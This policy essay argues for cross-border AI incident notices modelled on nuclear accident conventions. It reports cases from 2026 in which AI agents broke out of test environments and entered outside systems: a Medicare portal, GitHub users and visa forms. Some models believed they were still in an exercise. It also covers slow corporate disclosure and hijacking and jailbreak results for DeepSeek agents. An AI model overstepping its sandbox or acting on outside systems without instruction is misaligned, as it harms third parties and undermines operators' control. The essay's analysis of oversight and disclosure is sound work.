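China has used such notices too. It agreed in 2009 to exchange them with Russia, and it told the United States before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. But rivals may refuse to talk during the crises their hotlines were set up for. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

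Rival states may also use a warning channel for accusations. In 2013 Washington and Moscow began using their nuclear risk centres, which exchange missile launch notices, for cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. That was a legitimate use, but an official who receives complaints and accident reports through the same channel will be suspicious of the accident reports.

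### Who told whom in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had believed, or persuaded themselves, that they were still inside an exercise. In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, dating from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

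AISI's *Incident Report* on the British cyber test that went wrong in July counts 19 actions against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Before publishing the report, AISI notified GitHub, the American software platform where much of this took place, worked with it to notify the users involved, and contacted others affected. A rule like the one in the 1986 convention would have required Britain to give the warning because the agents ran there, even though American companies had made the models.

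| Case | When it happened | When the operator found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it could reach only two at first |
| AISI, cyber test | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before publishing in August |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic, false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |
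| Anthropic, US visa applications | May and August | By 8 October | 8 October |

Slow discovery caused most of the delay in several of these cases. Once Anthropic knew of the three break-ins, it took three days to contact the victims, but the earliest had happened about three months before. Neither of the two organisations it reached first had noticed anything. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident therefore rewards companies for not looking, unless they also have a duty to monitor their agents.

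### The Australian case

The Medicare break-in is the best documented, because the Australian government has released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the sequence of events. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs.

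Twenty-nine days later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it nine days after the email.

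Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public in New York on 23 September. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports that he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company took "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way. OpenAI replied that it had been working out what had happened and what information the agent had seen. It found no sign that the agent had read patient records.

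That is a reasonable explanation for a late report but a poor one for a late warning. Under the nuclear convention, a state sends the time, place and nature of an accident at once and the details when it has them. OpenAI could similarly have sent Canberra a two-sentence warning in mid-August.

OpenAI also treated the break-in purely as a software flaw. The inbox was the right address, or close to it, for reporting a flaw. But the email also had to convey that a company's agent had entered a government system without anyone telling it to, and the staff who read security tips don't decide how a government should respond to that. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of disclosure "inadequate". It also criticised the government, whose procedures worked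 well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a novel incident like this one.

The review recommends that ministers consider compulsory reporting with a deadline. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that Albanese's government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but that doing so created no new duty and set no start date. An Australian law would also be hard to apply to a company in San Francisco. Albanese has argued for global standards, and The Queenslander's *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reports that he thought further break-ins at government websites strengthened the case for them.

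### The American reporting rule

On 8 October Anthropic told the US State Department that a model under test had sent 20 visa applications through the department's public website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was meant to fill in a practice form but used the real one when the practice version failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

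The next day the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty for companies that fail to comply, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force then adopted its charter and asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design the reporting process, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

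NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance in the same week. They use the term "control incident" for cases where an agent, without being told to, does something significant that undermines the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They mainly treat cases in which an outsider tricks the model as a different kind of event. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The guidance provides channels for reporting both incidents and near-misses to the three agencies.

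A foreign government could adopt these definitions without learning any secret, and two governments that used them could compare their counts. Hoefer points out that a candid report also helps plaintiffs and prosecutors establish what a company knew and when. Companies will therefore write cautiously unless the law gives them some protection, and they may be even more cautious if foreign regulators can read their reports.

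Under the process Michael is designing, companies would report to US federal officials. A company could comply fully, and the Australian government would hear nothing until the company or the US government decided to tell it. Australia has a channel for receiving such news because it is a Five Eyes member. India, Brazil or China would depend on US goodwill, much as countries depended on each other's goodwill for warnings of nuclear accidents before 1986.

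Reports from victims would fill part of the gap, though victims can report only the attacks they notice. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

### What a notice could contain

The nuclear convention's list is fairly easy to adapt to AI. The right-hand column below uses facts that OpenAI and the Australian government have made public.

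| Entry | What the notifying state would send | The Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | When the agent acted and which systems it entered | 19 June, Medicare statistics portal |
| Source | The operator, and whether the model is on sale | OpenAI; an internal agent without the usual safeguards |
| Cause | The task, in general terms | Research on medical spending |
| Extent | What the agent read, changed or copied | Aggregate statistics, file names and program settings; it also wrote files to the server |
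| Outlook | Whether it still has access, and who else may be affected | No sign of continuing access; several other Australian government sites involved |
| Advice | What owners should check | Logs for June |

The software flaw is deliberately left out. Its details would go only to Services Australia, which can fix it, under the ordinary rules of coordinated disclosure. Everything else could go to any government, since none of it explains how the agent got in.

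Governments would have to agree on when the duty applies. A sensible trigger would be an agent entering, or trying to enter, a system in another country without permission and without instruction from the agent's operator. The home state should keep reports of near-misses inside one company to itself, since there would be many and foreign governments could do nothing about them. Warnings about military models would probably have to be voluntary, as they are for nuclear weapons, or the major powers would not join.

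An international body would also have to keep the contact list and the record of notices. The OECD already runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which is useful for research, but a government could not rely on it for warnings. For example, the AI-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the break-ins to between April and July, leaving out the one from January.

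### What the United States and China could share

Bucknall and colleagues (2025) examine which safety research geopolitical rivals could do together and identify four dangers. Joint work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They assess verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations for these dangers, and find verification and shared protocols the most suitable for cooperation.

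Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as that it passed a test, without taking possession of it. Rival states need verification more than allies do, and each side gains from being able to check the other. The sealed tests that Google DeepMind and others have tried are one form of verification. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how to run a test, or when to report an incident and to whom. They contain few secrets, and a procedure that makes one country's laboratories safer does not weaken the other's.

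An incident notice avoids most of the secrecy problems of joint evaluations. The notice follows a protocol, and the recipient can check the contents against its own logs. The main objection is that states can easily sign a protocol and then neglect it, as has happened with the yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries are permanent members of the UN Security Council, which heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face on 23 September 2026, the day Albanese announced the Medicare break-in.

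Scientists have gone further than officials. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Beijing agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Autonomy tests measure roughly these abilities, so researchers on both sides at least agree on what would be alarming.

A warning to China also needs a recipient. In February 2025 Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. It is a network whose members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a single testing agency like AISI. The Shanghai laboratory does test models, and in July 2025 it published results for several leading models in seven areas, including cyber attack, biology, self-replication and deception. It sorted them into green,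 yellow and red zones and placed none in the red zone.

Its colour scheme is a verdict in the sense used throughout this subject, and British or American testers could compare it with their own thresholds. The association would be a natural partner for this technical exchange, but an urgent notice about a break-in at a ministry should go to a government office that is staffed at night rather than to the association.

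### Testing a rival's open models

Much of the argument about access no longer applies when a developer releases its model's weights. Chinese companies have published many of their best models, so an American, British or Kenyan institute can download one and test it for as long as it likes, without asking Beijing or the company. China can do the same with American open models, but not with the strongest American models, which are closed. Washington has also shown that it can withdraw those models from foreigners overnight.

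CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models at the end of September 2025. It ran the models' weights on its own machines, tested them on 19 benchmarks, and compared the results with those of American models. The finding most relevant to autonomy concerned hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on the leading American models. That model also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

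The comparison is a fair measure of what a criminal can do with a downloaded model. It is a less fair measure of how carefully each company runs its own service, because a company can add filters around a model it hosts, while a downloaded copy has none.

Anyone with the equipment, including other governments, can repeat CAISI's findings on open models such as DeepSeek's and GLM-5.2, which is rare for findings about dangerous capability. AISI found that open models trail closed ones on cyber by four to seven months. Mythos 5, which was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test, came out in June 2026, so open models with similar cyber skill would appear roughly between October 2026 and January 2027 if that lag holds. The lag applies only to skill, so it cannot be used to predict whether those models would overstep their instructions as Mythos 5 did.

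Open weights make incident reporting harder. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, the company had records of the run and eventually read them. If someone in a third country had run an open model on rented computers, no developer would have had a record, and neither Washington nor Beijing would have had anything to report. A reporting duty on developers covers only the agents they run, so governments will also need reports from victims.

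### Propaganda and intelligence

Rivals have good reason to suspect each other's warnings. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used them to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous and short-sighted. The evaluation also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. A Chinese official could easily dismiss the hijacking result along with the politics, although it is the result that Chinese users of DeepSeek most need. The administration reportedly made the imbalance worse by ordering CAISI to stop publishing on American models.

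Warnings about a country's own models raise a different suspicion, that the warning is a boast. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' tools. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI's disclosure to Australia went to an obscure inbox and ended in a public rebuke. But a government could still use an apology for such an incident to exaggerate its country's lead.

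Recipients can protect themselves better against false incident notices than against false capability claims. If Washington told Beijing that an agent had entered a certain server on a certain night, the server's administrators could check, whereas Beijing could not verify a claim that an unreleased American model could break into power stations. Services Australia's own staff confirmed the flaw five days after OpenAI's email.

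The fear of espionage is harder to address. The recipient of a notice learns what kind of internal agents a company runs and how long the company takes to catch them. The recipient's reply may reveal how well it watches its own networks, and a hostile service could send vague warnings to see which systems the other side hurries to inspect. A fixed format limits this, because states can easily recognise and refuse requests for anything outside the listed entries. A rule that recipients need only confirm receipt would also help.

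The two governments could begin with incidents that are over, where the company has already closed the access and told the system's owner. Such notices have little intelligence value and would test whether the contact points work. But a government that received only old news would have reason to ask what else its rival knew. The next step would be to send a first message within a day or two of discovery. American and Chinese companies would then have to accept that the rival government might hear of an embarrassing failure before their customers did.
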